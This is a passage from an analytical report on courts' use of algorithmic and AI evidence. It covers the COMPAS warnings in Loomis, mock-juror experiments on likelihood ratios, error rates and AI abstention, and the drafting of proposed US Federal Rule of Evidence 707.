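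The result may also partly reflect the trial's design. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that the design of such an experiment can change how much judges respond to the predictions. For example, a judge who gets scores in only some cases might treat them differently from one who gets them in every case.

Stated scepticism is also a poor guide to behaviour. In late 2022, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including judges. They expressed doubts about algorithms, but when forecasting reoffending they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. In a sentencing exercise, they used an algorithm's advice about as much as a judge's, but less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's. A written warning might therefore make readers sceptical without changing their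 decisions.

### A direct test of the cautions

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings that the Wisconsin court had ordered in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. In the study, 878 Americans with jury experience considered 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed the participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying who would reoffend.

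Rewriting the warnings in plain language or telling participants that the machine's accuracy was low made essentially no difference. Only combining strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers had a clear effect. Participants then followed the advice less often, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth.

The bail decisions may have stayed the same because people decide by a rough threshold. If someone refuses bail when the risk seems to be above 50 percent, a warning that lowers their estimate from 75 to 65 percent won't change their decision.

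It is less surprising that the participants did not get better at identifying reoffenders, since a standing warning applies equally to every score. If a reader responds by taking ten points off every estimate, more defendants may get bail, but the reader will still rank them in the same order from safest to most dangerous.

The participants were not judges, and they were deciding bail, whereas the Wisconsin cautions are for sentencing. A judge who sees the same cautions every week might learn to use them, or might stop reading them. The experiment is still the most direct evidence here on the wording the court chose, and it gives little reason to think the cautions help people judge a score's accuracy.

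### Can a judge act on a caution without a number?

The Wisconsin court had a serious argument for leaving the matter to judges. Before these tools existed, decisions about treatment and supervision often depended on intuition, which nobody had validated either. Excluding the score would give the judge less information without guaranteeing a better decision. Corrections staff are expected to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases because it does not account for some circumstances, and the court expected judges to use their discretion in the same way. For example, a judge who knows that the defendant has become seriously ill since the assessment can reasonably discount a score that ignores the illness.

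This works when the judge has information that the tool lacks, but the cautions concern a weakness in the tool that the judge cannot measure. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment on the case in the Harvard Law Review, objects that the cautions omit how strong the criticisms are, so judges cannot tell how much to discount a score. It adds that a number can act as an anchor, pulling a judge's estimate towards it even when the judge knows the number is weak.

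The caution about minority offenders shows how hard it is to know what to do. The Wisconsin court cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge might conclude that a Black defendant's high score overstates the risk, but that doesn't follow. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people:

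| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500, of whom 300 reoffend (60%) | 200, of whom 120 reoffend (60%) |
| Low scores | 500, of whom 100 reoffend (20%) | 800, of whom 160 reoffend (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders with high scores | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

People in group A who never reoffend are three times as likely to have a high score as their counterparts in group B, which is unfair to them. But a high score means a 60 percent risk in both groups, so a judge who lowers the estimate for group A will underestimate the risk. Lowering it would be right if only 45 percent of the high scorers in group A reoffended. A judge can't tell from the court's caution which situation applies, so a conscientious judge who acts on it could make the estimate worse.

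A more useful caution would state how many of every 100 Wisconsin defendants with the same score committed a new crime within two years, with separate figures for groups large enough to measure. The judge would be just as free to disagree with the tool. But someone would first have to do the kind of research that the Supreme Court of Canada required of the prison service. Abrahamson's proposal that judges discuss the tool's weaknesses on the record depends on the same research, because without it a judge could do little more than repeat the cautions.

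## Experiments on how jurors and judges use error rates and limits

In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, the Wisconsin cautions reached the participants and changed their estimates of risk, but not their bail decisions. That is one of four ways in which a warning can fail:

- Nobody discloses it. For example, a candidate list may not mention that the software first failed to find a face.
- The reader has it but doesn't notice it.
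- The reader notices it but misunderstands it.
- The reader understands it but doesn't use it.

Experiments reveal little about disclosure, because the researchers provide the information themselves. They reveal more about how jurors and judges use that information, which matters because clearer wording cannot help a reader who overlooks the warning. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) calls for AI systems to state their uncertainty, but notes that researchers are still working out how to communicate it effectively.

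### Overlooking a perfect alibi

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 American adults to act as face examiners. Each participant compared a surveillance picture of a robber with three men whom face recognition software had supposedly found. All three were presumably innocent. The researchers randomly gave one man a history of similar crimes, another a past in the Coast Guard, and the third the alibi of being in prison during the robbery.

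Of the 84 people who picked one of the men, 43 chose the one with the criminal history, 19 chose the Coast Guard veteran and 22 chose the prisoner. The researchers suspect that some participants noticed that the prisoner had been in prison but missed that he was there during the crime. Only 14 percent of participants made fewer than two mistakes on an attention check with six statements about the candidates.

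In another search, the researchers randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the man with a score of 98 as looking most like the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the man with 84, but they picked all three about equally often. The faces in this search were white and those in the other search were Black, so the experiment can't show whether a life story sways people more than a confidence score does.

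Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding such scores until the examiner has recorded a judgment. An out-of-range flag on the probe image could safely appear earlier, because it describes the picture's quality and doesn't favour any candidate.

Jurors may also miss signs that an expert is claiming too much. Springer, a research assistant at the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), describes a finding that how strongly a forensic match was worded had little impact on jurors. Training may help. FIU News' *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* reports that a short video taught mock jurors to recognise low-quality fingerprint testimony and adjust their evaluations of it, without making them distrust fingerprint evidence in general. This is more useful than a general fall in trust, which would also weaken good evidence.

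### When a million counts for less than ten

Researchers measure how much weight people give a likelihood ratio by asking for their beliefs before and after they hear it. Suppose a mock juror first thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the defendant left a trace, which is odds of 0.25. After the expert testifies, the juror says 60 percent, or odds of 1.5. The juror has multiplied the odds by 6, so the "effective" likelihood ratio is 6, whatever figure the expert gave.

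*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers on how people understand these ratios. When experts presented a ratio of 1 million, the median effective ratio was often below 10. This happened whether the expert gave a likelihood ratio, the probability of a random match or a verbal description of the strength of the evidence.

At first sight people simply misunderstand the figure, but some of the discount may be reasonable. Suppose one innocent person in a million would match by chance, and laboratory mistakes produce a false match for one innocent person in 1,000. If the true source always matches, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of:

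1 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 999

A juror who allowed for such mistakes would be right to treat a ratio of a million as about a thousand. An effective ratio of 10 would be justified only if the laboratory reported a false match for about one innocent person in ten.

The way researchers ask the question can also lower the result. In seven of the papers, researchers asked about guilt, although the ratio concerned only the source of the trace. A participant may accept that the DNA on a gun is the defendant's and still think the defendant touched the gun innocently. If participants must answer in whole percentages from 1 to 99, the effective ratio cannot exceed 99 × 99, or 9,801.

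People give more weight to strong evidence than to weak evidence, but perhaps only crudely. The National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes a simulation by the psychologist Kristy Martire, in which mock jurors read incriminating forensic reports and said how the reports changed their view of the defendant's guilt. Morrison and colleagues report that a ratio of 450 had more effect than one of 4.5, but 495,000 had no more effect than 450. In a later experiment by another group, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect, while 550, 5,500 and 550,000 had a larger effect that was about equal for all three.

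The reviewers suggest that people's reactions jump at some ratio between 100 and 450 and are roughly flat on either side. This idea comes from comparing studies with different designs, so they want new experiments to test it. If the idea is right, jurors would hardly have reacted to the correction in *Williams*, where the ratio fell from 270,000 to 60,000. Jurors might also treat a ratio of 30 from a badly calibrated voice system much like the correct ratio of 3.

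### Words or numbers?

A well-calibrated test of a poor recording often produces a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. Such evidence slightly supports the prosecution, but people can take it as support for the defence. Psychologists call this the weak-evidence effect. In a 2014 experiment by Martire and colleagues, 64 percent of participants showed the effect when the expert stated the conclusion only in words, such as "weak or limited" support, compared with 13 percent when the expert gave a number.

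The effect could keep people from recognising that several weak findings can add up to a strong case. Three independent findings with ratios of 4 have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Someone who mistook each for a ratio of 1/2 would get 1/8 and conclude that the evidence as a whole favoured the defence.

Numbers can lead to a different mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy, in which people treat the likelihood ratio as the odds that the defendant is the source and so ignore the rest of the evidence. In 2015 William Thompson and Eryn Newman gave people eligible for jury service a case with DNA or shoeprint evidence. They varied the strength of the evidence and how the expert expressed it, then asked whether certain interpretations were correct. Bali and colleagues ran a similar test in 2021.

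| How the expert stated the strength | Showed the weak-evidence effect (2014) | Accepted the fallacy (2015) | Accepted the fallacy (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 13% | 86% | 93% |
| Probability of a random match | Not tested | 78% | 74% |
| Words alone | 64% | 26% | 84% |
| Words with the full scale of terms | 32% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mark on a line | 38% | Not tested | Not tested |

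In the 2015 study, people committed the fallacy much less often when the testimony used words instead of numbers, but this was not the case in the 2021 study. The 2015 questions may also have exaggerated the problem with numbers, because the false statements resembled the numerical testimony and participants may have agreed with them because the wording was familiar. When researchers instead compared people's beliefs before and after the testimony, between 2 and 17 percent seemed to commit the fallacy.

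The best-supported choice is to give the number and to print the whole scale beside any verbal label. This reduces the risk that people will treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. It does not reliably lead them to weigh evidence correctly, and Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research cannot show which format is best. They recommend that future research focus on numbers, partly because terms such as "moderate support" have no fixed meaning without the numerical ranges behind them. All five reviewers had helped run some of the experiments, though they criticise their own designs as well as others'.

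In Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, few participants updated their beliefs correctly, even when an expert explained the likelihood ratio. They watched videos of an expert who gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000, with or without an explanation. Seven of the 232 people who heard the explanation updated correctly (3 percent), compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it (0.7 percent). These counts exclude correct-looking answers from people who started at even odds, because the fallacy and the correct method give the same result at those odds.

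Nearly everyone who saw the explanation was still unable to use the figure correctly, and the explanation may have been part of the reason. Its first example started from even odds, which made the likelihood ratio and the final odds the same number and may have taught some viewers the fallacy. The explanation also used a ratio of 4 instead of the one in the testimony. A better explanation might work.

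### When an error rate changes the verdict

Understanding a limit does not guarantee that people will act on it. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, tested the effect on verdicts with 897 people recruited online. They read about a convenience store robbery in which only one piece of evidence linked the defendant to the crime. The researchers varied three things:

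- the evidence was a fingerprint or a voice comparison;
- the expert declared a match or gave a likelihood ratio;
- the judge's instructions were generic or included an error rate.

The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher for fingerprint evidence than for voice evidence. For example, if 30 percent of participants had convicted on the voice evidence, about 75 percent would have convicted on the fingerprint evidence.

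According to CSAFE's 2020 summary of the study, the error rate reduced guilty votes only when the expert had declared a fingerprint match. It did not reduce them when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio or when the evidence was a voice comparison. People may have already doubted voice evidence, so the error rate may not have surprised them. They may also have assumed that the likelihood ratio already accounted for mistakes.

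That assumption would be dangerous with forensic software, because a likelihood ratio from a DNA program covers the uncertainty in its model but not the chance that a laboratory swapped two samples or that the mixture had more contributors than the analyst entered. Many of these tools produce likelihood ratios, and a separate warning may have little effect if jurors take the ratio as a complete account of the uncertainty. The experiment did not test an out-of-range flag, which might work better than a general error rate because it gives a reason to doubt the result in the case at hand.

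CSAFE reports that participants who thought it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one were less likely to vote guilty. Two jurors could therefore understand an error rate equally well and still reach different verdicts.

Jurors may also judge the expert instead of the method. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, describes an experiment by Schweitzer in which the examiner's experience seemed to influence mock jurors more than scientific validation of the method did. Experience did not seem to affect their verdicts. The finding is still a problem for any rule that relies on jurors to value validation, because an examiner can have decades of experience with an untested method.

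### Telling people that the software has abstained

An abstention should be easier to understand than a likelihood ratio because it gives no number to interpret. In two experiments, the abstention message itself changed what people did, although researchers have often assumed that people decide after an abstention just as they would without the software.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and asked whether an animal was present. The software had abstained on all 80 photographs because a person was more likely to be right. For each photograph, participants saw no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both.

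Participants were right 58.4 percent of the time with no message and 61.9 percent when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers think the message led people to expect a hard photograph and concentrate more. When the software was wrong, showing people only its prediction lowered their accuracy to 41.9 percent, which is worse than guessing.

The published averages imply an accuracy of about 59 percent when people saw both messages, so adding the prediction cancelled most of the warning's benefit. This supports Judge Curiel's concern in *Ortiz* that jurors would struggle to disregard a ratio of 542 million even if they decided the sample was out of range. A tool that abstains should probably withhold the doubtful result from the person deciding. The laboratory could keep that result in a separate record for the defence to examine.

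*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) shows a risk in having AI abstain. The researchers recruited 259 doctors and other clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine patients with severe breathing problems and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A patient could have all three conditions or none.

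The clinicians assessed the first three patients alone. For the other six they had an AI system that gave a separate prediction for each condition. Half the group, chosen at random, saw every prediction. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to mislead them. These were the results for the conditions on which the AI was likely to mislead:

| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
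|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention removed the increase in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed about 11 more of every 100 necessary treatments than when they worked alone, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy fell from 62 to 55 percent, which could be due to chance.

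The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. The visible predictions may also have drawn attention away from the conditions without one. The extra missed treatments were concentrated among clinicians who had never used such a tool, but experienced users also differed from them in age and profession.

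A detective could make the same mistake when reading a forensic report. If a DNA program gives likelihood ratios for two suspects and abstains on a third, the detective may conclude that it has cleared the third. The report should state that the program has not tested the proposition about the third suspect, and that the missing result favours neither side.

The two studies are compatible because their designs differ. The wildlife task had one question per picture, while the clinicians had to combine visible and missing predictions for the same patient. The comparisons also differ, because Bondi's participants knew they were working with an AI even when they saw no message, whereas the clinicians assessed their first three patients before hearing about the system. Finally, the clinicians' AI abstained almost perfectly because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions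 to hide, while a real detector would miss some of the misleading predictions.

### Can cross-examination do the work?

Many lawyers would say that a printed warning is the wrong way to present a system's limits. A defence expert can explain how a limit affects the sample in the case, and a lawyer can make the prosecution's witness admit the limit in front of the jury. In *Gissantaner*, the appeal court relied on this reasoning when it left the missing false positive rates to cross-examination.

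William Thompson and Nicholas Scurich tested a bite-mark expert's testimony on jurors from a county courthouse. According to Knowt's *Study Notes*, an unsigned summary, the jurors found the expert less credible and were less likely to convict when the expert admitted that the analysis was subjective or that potentially biasing information had been available.

Morrison and colleagues report that, in the study with videoed testimony, participants who thought better of the expert and the methods gave more weight to the likelihood ratio. Cross-examination might therefore influence jurors more than a printed error rate does, because it can change what they think of the whole testimony.

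A fall in convictions does not show that jurors are using a limit well, since cross-examination might reduce guilty votes just as much when the sample is within that limit. An experiment could test this by giving some jurors an in-range result and others an out-of-range one, with an equally skilful lawyer challenging both. The fingerprint video is more encouraging because its viewers responded to the quality of the testimony.

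Cross-examination also comes late, and it depends on disclosure, a lawyer who recognises the problem and a witness who can answer. The expert's own side may then restore confidence with further questions. Cooper, Scanlon and Shooter (2025) studied both kinds of questioning in *Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence*. A flag in the report is therefore better seen as an aid to the lawyer than as a substitute, since the lawyer can use it to decide what to ask about.

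### From a ten-minute study to a trial

Mock jurors have much less time and less at stake than real ones. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, participants spent an average of about 14 minutes on one study and 8 on another. *3D-printed models in the courtroom* points out that reading a transcript is very different from hearing live evidence over days or weeks, knowing that the verdict will change people's lives. Real jurors might therefore notice a warning that a hurried online participant would miss. But they might also overlook one, because a caution that takes up a tenth of a short transcript might be one sentence in a week of testimony.

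Jurors also decide together, while all 17 papers in the review by Morrison and colleagues collected answers from individuals. Hans, in *Juries Judging Science*, includes group deliberation among the things that affect how well juries handle science. Suppose 3 percent of jurors can apply a likelihood ratio correctly after an explanation. The chance that a jury of twelve includes at least one of them is:

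1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31

Without the explanation, if 0.7 percent of jurors reach the correct answer, the chance that a jury of twelve includes at least one of them is about 8 percent. That juror could correct the others, but would have to persuade up to eleven people who had reached a different answer.

Most of these experiments on legal evidence involve human experts, and people may react differently to AI. Runyon (2025), in *AI evidence in jury trials*, warns that jurors are prone to treat AI output as factual. But in *Hypothetical Courtroom*, a student study, participants became less confident in an expert after learning that the expert had used AI. Neither source shows whether jurors would respond sensibly if told that a particular AI result was out of range. Jurors who trust all AI might ignore that warning, while those who distrust it all would give too little weight to a sound result.

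Judges and lawyers may do better than jurors, but they are harder to recruit for experiments. In a 1998 study by Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken, participants read excerpts from court transcripts and said whether the reasoning was correct. Criminal-justice professionals accepted the prosecutor's fallacy 15 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for forensic science students and 69 percent for forensic medicine students. Practice or training may help, although 15 percent is still high for people whose work includes spotting such mistakes.

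Judges can also ask questions, which jurors in an online study cannot. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence* gives American judges cards with questions to ask about the source and verification of AI evidence. A judge who asks whether anyone has tested the tool on similar inputs could discover a limit that the report left out. The experiments on wording do not address such omissions.

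## The proposed US Rule 707 on evidence produced by AI

A judge who asks whether anyone tested a tool on similar inputs may uncover a limit that the report left out. When an expert testifies about the tool's output, Rule 702 gives federal judges a reason to ask this question, but no federal rule clearly does so when there is no expert. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted Rule 707 to fill this gap. It published one version in August 2025, rewrote it in May 2026, and then set the new version aside for more study.

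### How a result can avoid Rule 702

At a trial involving the dark frame from the car-park camera, the prosecution could call an expert in facial recognition, and the defence could then use Rule 702 to challenge the program's reliability on such pictures. The prosecution could instead call the detective to testify only to submitting the frame and receiving a name with a score of 0.94. It is unclear whether Rule 702 would then apply, because the detective would give no expert opinion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules uses facial recognition as its own example of this problem.

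The defence could still object under Rule 901(b)(9), which requires evidence that a process "produces an accurate result". This standard is easy to meet, because the judge need only decide that a reasonable jury could find the result accurate. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can even replace the witness. Under Rule 702, however, the judge must personally find it more likely than not that the method is reliable. A judge who thought there was a 40 percent chance that the program works on dark frames might admit the match under Rule 901 but should exclude it under Rule 702.

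The hearsay rule is little help either. It generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone said outside court, so that the jury can hear that person cross-examined. The committee thinks the rule probably does not cover AI output, because nobody can cross-examine a program.

### From the first text to the redraft

The August 2025 version required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if that rule would have applied to the same conclusion from a witness. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments." The committee chose a new rule over another amendment to Rule 702 because it had amended that rule as recently as 2023 and thought a passage about machines was too specific for a general rule.

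By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, since it might cover a fax or an email. They also thought the exemption was too vague, and they disagreed about whether the evidence should ever be admissible without an expert.

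Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, prepared three redrafts. One always required an expert to satisfy the judge that the output was reliable. Another also required an expert to testify before the jury. Members preferred a compromise in which an expert is ordinarily necessary but the judge can make exceptions.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" | Products of artificial intelligence |
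| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts open to judicial notice |
| Standard | Refers to Rule 702 | Sets out the same four requirements |
| Expert | Text does not require one | Ordinarily required to show reliability |
| Advance notice | Discussed only in the note | Condition of admissibility |

### The redraft, clause by clause

Clause (a) applies when a party offers AI output without an expert and Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a witness. The second condition separates copying from analysis. At the committee's May meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that extracts data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but using an AI tool to infer relationships between people from those contents is expert work.

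The side offering the output must then meet the same four requirements as under Rule 702. An output based on an out-of-range input would usually fail the fourth, which requires reliable application to the case. The text of Rule 707 omits the words "more likely than not", which the committee added to Rule 702 in 2023. The draft note says that this standard applies to Rule 707, and a proposed change to Rule 104(a) would make it explicit for admissibility questions generally.

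Clause (b) ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof. The draft note suggests convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked on the rule from the start, pointed out that the clause uses the word "providing" for the expert. Roth took this to mean that a written statement might be enough, as it sometimes is in *Daubert* hearings. The defence might then have nobody to question.

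Under clause (c), the evidence is admissible only if the other side gets reasonable notice, so that it has a fair opportunity to respond. The committee deliberately set no deadline. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be necessary. The clause requires a party to give notice that it intends to use the output, but not to disclose the validated range or any warnings the software gave.

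Clause (d) exempts facts open to judicial notice, meaning that a court may accept them without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps, which anyone can check. The draft note instead describes the exemption as covering cases where the reliability of the AI process is open to judicial notice. A face matcher can be reliable on one photograph and unreliable on the next, so a court that took notice of its reliability in general could exempt the car-park frame along with the clear portraits. Elizabeth Shapiro, speaking for the Justice Department, called judicial notice too subjective to exempt accepted technologies reliably. Roth expected courts to settle on suitable technologies after a transition period.

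The definition of AI in clause (e) comes from a 2020 federal statute. It covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This could be read to include a breath tester that estimates blood alcohol with a fixed formula, since the rule no longer exempts simple instruments. A narrower reading could leave out conventional software that draws equally complex conclusions. Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That wording suits the problem better, because an untested input can cause errors in a program whether it learned its rules from data or a programmer wrote them.

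### What the judge would check

The draft note lists five matters that judges would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represents the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand";
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
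- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it;
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why the process works.

The similarity test comes closest to requiring a validated range. For the car-park frame, the prosecution would need tests on night-time pictures with partly hidden faces, preferably with the same version of the software and a database of similar size. The British measurement laboratory's test of the police database would not be enough, because it used only good photographs.

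Capra's rejected rule for forensic experts contained much the same idea. It is now one of five items listed in a note, and a judge can weigh it against the other four or give it little attention. The note does not define "sufficiently similar", so each side can describe the task as broadly or as narrowly as suits it. The voice scientists' consensus offers a better approach, in which the analyst names the features known to affect accuracy and chooses test recordings that share them.

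A judge who has only a tool's training data would have to guess at its error rate, which test results show more directly. A developer may train a face matcher on thousands of dark photographs without measuring how often it fails on them, which leaves dark photographs outside its validated range. Another matcher might do well in a large test on dark photographs despite having trained on few.

Some AI systems reach results that nobody can explain. Under the draft note, the judge should usually find that such a system's method has not been shown to be reliable. An expert can overcome this by describing the system's training and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. This is sensible because a convincing explanation can be wrong, while a good test measures how often the answers are right. But the average error rate could be low even if the system is often wrong on inputs like the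 one in the case, so the judge needs to apply the similarity test to those studies too.

### *Weber* and *Puloka*

Opponents of the rule argue that judges can already deal with unreliable AI evidence. Two state courts did so in 2024, when they applied the *Frye* test and found that the AI tools lacked the general acceptance it requires (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025).

*Matter of Weber* was a New York dispute over a family trust that had kept a property in the Bahamas. An expert calculated what the trust had lost by not selling the property and used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to check the sums. The expert could not recall the prompt or explain how Copilot worked. The judge then tried a similar calculation, asking Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 in a certain investment fund would have grown to by a later date. The answers ranged from about $948,000 to $951,000.

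The judge also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and the response was, in effect, that experts should verify them first. This is a general warning, since Copilot would probably produce a similar response whether a calculation was right or wrong. Comparing answers from the three computers was a more useful test because it showed that the same question could produce different results, although they differed by only about 0.3 percent. Matching answers would have proved less, because all three could have contained the same mistake.

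A general-purpose chatbot has no established validated range for work like this. It accepts almost any question, and a good score on a published set of problems does not show how often it gets a particular kind of trust calculation right. Without the prompt, nobody could know what the input had been. An accountant can check an investment calculation from the fund's prices without knowing anything about the chatbot. A face match or a DNA likelihood ratio cannot be checked this way, so the court has to rely on tests of the tool.

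The *Weber* judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing on whether to admit it. This goes further than Rule 702, which does not require a judge to make findings unless someone objects.

In *State v. Puloka*, a triple-murder case in Washington State, the defence wanted to show jurors a phone video that an expert had enhanced with commercial AI software. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and jurors could have mistaken the detail the software generated for recorded detail. The judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and because it could confuse the issues and lead to a time-consuming trial within the trial.

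Both rulings support the view that judges can recognise weak AI evidence without a new rule. However, they do not address the gap that Rule 707 would fill, because in both cases an expert had used the tool and the other side could question that expert. Both rulings also depended on general acceptance, which is a crude substitute for a validated range because it can lead a court to exclude a new method that works well on the input in the case, or to admit an established method on an input that nobody has tested.

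### Is there a problem to solve?

The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. Shapiro told the committee that the problem was still "anticipatory", and that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. The American Bar Association also considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

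These opponents have another argument under existing law. Rule 701 forbids lay witnesses to give opinions based on specialised knowledge, so a judge could treat the detective's testimony about the face match as expert evidence and apply Rule 702. But if the detective only reads out the name and score, the prosecution can reply that the witness has given no opinion.

Few actual cases are on record. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness said he or she had searched case law up to January 2026 and found no attempts to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Owens told the committee that federal defenders were already seeing AI-generated evidence offered without an expert in their cases. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said this was happening, especially in criminal cases.

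Both accounts can be true, because a search of case law finds only disputes that led to a ruling. If a defence lawyer does not object to a printout, or the defendant pleads guilty after seeing it, there may be no ruling. The witness's search also concerned generative AI, such as chatbots, while the committee's main worry includes tools like face matchers. The defenders' experience is therefore stronger evidence for the problem than the search is against it, though neither shows how common the problem is.

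The best argument for acting early is that rulemaking is slow, so if rulemakers wait for many documented failures, the rule will arrive several years after them. The best argument for waiting is that a definition of AI written now could be out of date by the time it takes effect. Judges would also have to spend time deciding which ordinary programs count as AI, even when nobody doubts the programs' results.

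Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees there is a gap but would fill it differently. Solum (2026) recommends Bellin's article and reprints its abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*. Bellin finds existing rules mostly adequate, since experts must already show that their AI tools are reliable. But no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied.

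This would rightly put the obstacle at the point where a lay witness repeats the output. Its value for untested inputs would depend on the exceptions. The current exception for routine business records requires the opponent to show that a record is untrustworthy. If courts applied that exception to AI output, a defendant might have to prove that the car-park frame was out of range. In *Ortiz* and *Williams*, the equivalent burden fell on the prosecution.

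### With or without an expert

Some critics feared that the first draft would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) praised the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Parties might prefer a printout to an expert because only the expert will face cross-examination, and they could read a rule that lists the requirements for admitting printouts as encouragement to use them.

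Roth replied in a letter that "the status quo already allows this", Law360 reports. Roth told the committee in May that a judge could currently admit an analytical conclusion from Cellebrite through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

The rule could tighten or loosen practice, depending on what judges do today. If they usually admit face matches through a detective, the rule would add a requirement. If they usually insist on an expert, a rule that describes how to do without one might persuade some to stop insisting. The redraft reduces that risk by making an expert the normal requirement, but does not remove it, because the expert only has to satisfy the judge. Once the judge admits the output, the prosecution can present it to the jury with no expert to question.

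The draft note acknowledges this disadvantage and suggests that opponents could attack the output with reports, data, their own experts or examples of inconsistent results. That moves much of the work and expense to the opposing side, which in a criminal case is often a public defender with many other clients.

There is a good case for always requiring an expert. A validation study can show that a method works in general, but the people who ran it never saw the sample in the case, so someone has to compare that sample with the ones in the study. Under questioning in *Ortiz*, the analyst conceded doubt about a sixth contributor, and the likelihood ratio had not reflected that doubt.

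The case for exceptions rests mainly on cost and fairness. A defendant who wants to support an alibi with an AI analysis of phone records may not be able to afford an expert, and defendants do offer AI evidence, as in *Puloka*. For a widely tested program and an ordinary input, an expert might add little to the published error rates. The compromise seems right if judges reserve the exception for cases in which something other than a general study shows that the test conditions apply to the input. The redraft does not state this limit, and judges could come to accept an expert's unavailability or expense as "exceptional circumstances".

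Other critics wanted Rule 707 to have standards separate from Rule 702's. Capra advised against this because experts often present AI output, and a court would then have to apply one standard to the expert and another to the program for the same result.

### Could an AI vouch for itself?

Some commenters argued that future AI might be "self-validating", which would make a strict expert requirement obsolete. The *Weber* judge tried the weakest form of this by asking the chatbot about its own reliability. In a stronger form, the software could respond to each new input by collecting samples that share the input's conditions and have known answers, testing itself on them, and reporting the error rate along with the result.

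That would automate the test that voice scientists recommend for each case. It would be faster and cheaper than a test run by people, and cost has been a serious obstacle. A judge might learn more from an automatic test on 500 similar recordings than from an expert who had never tested the software under those conditions.

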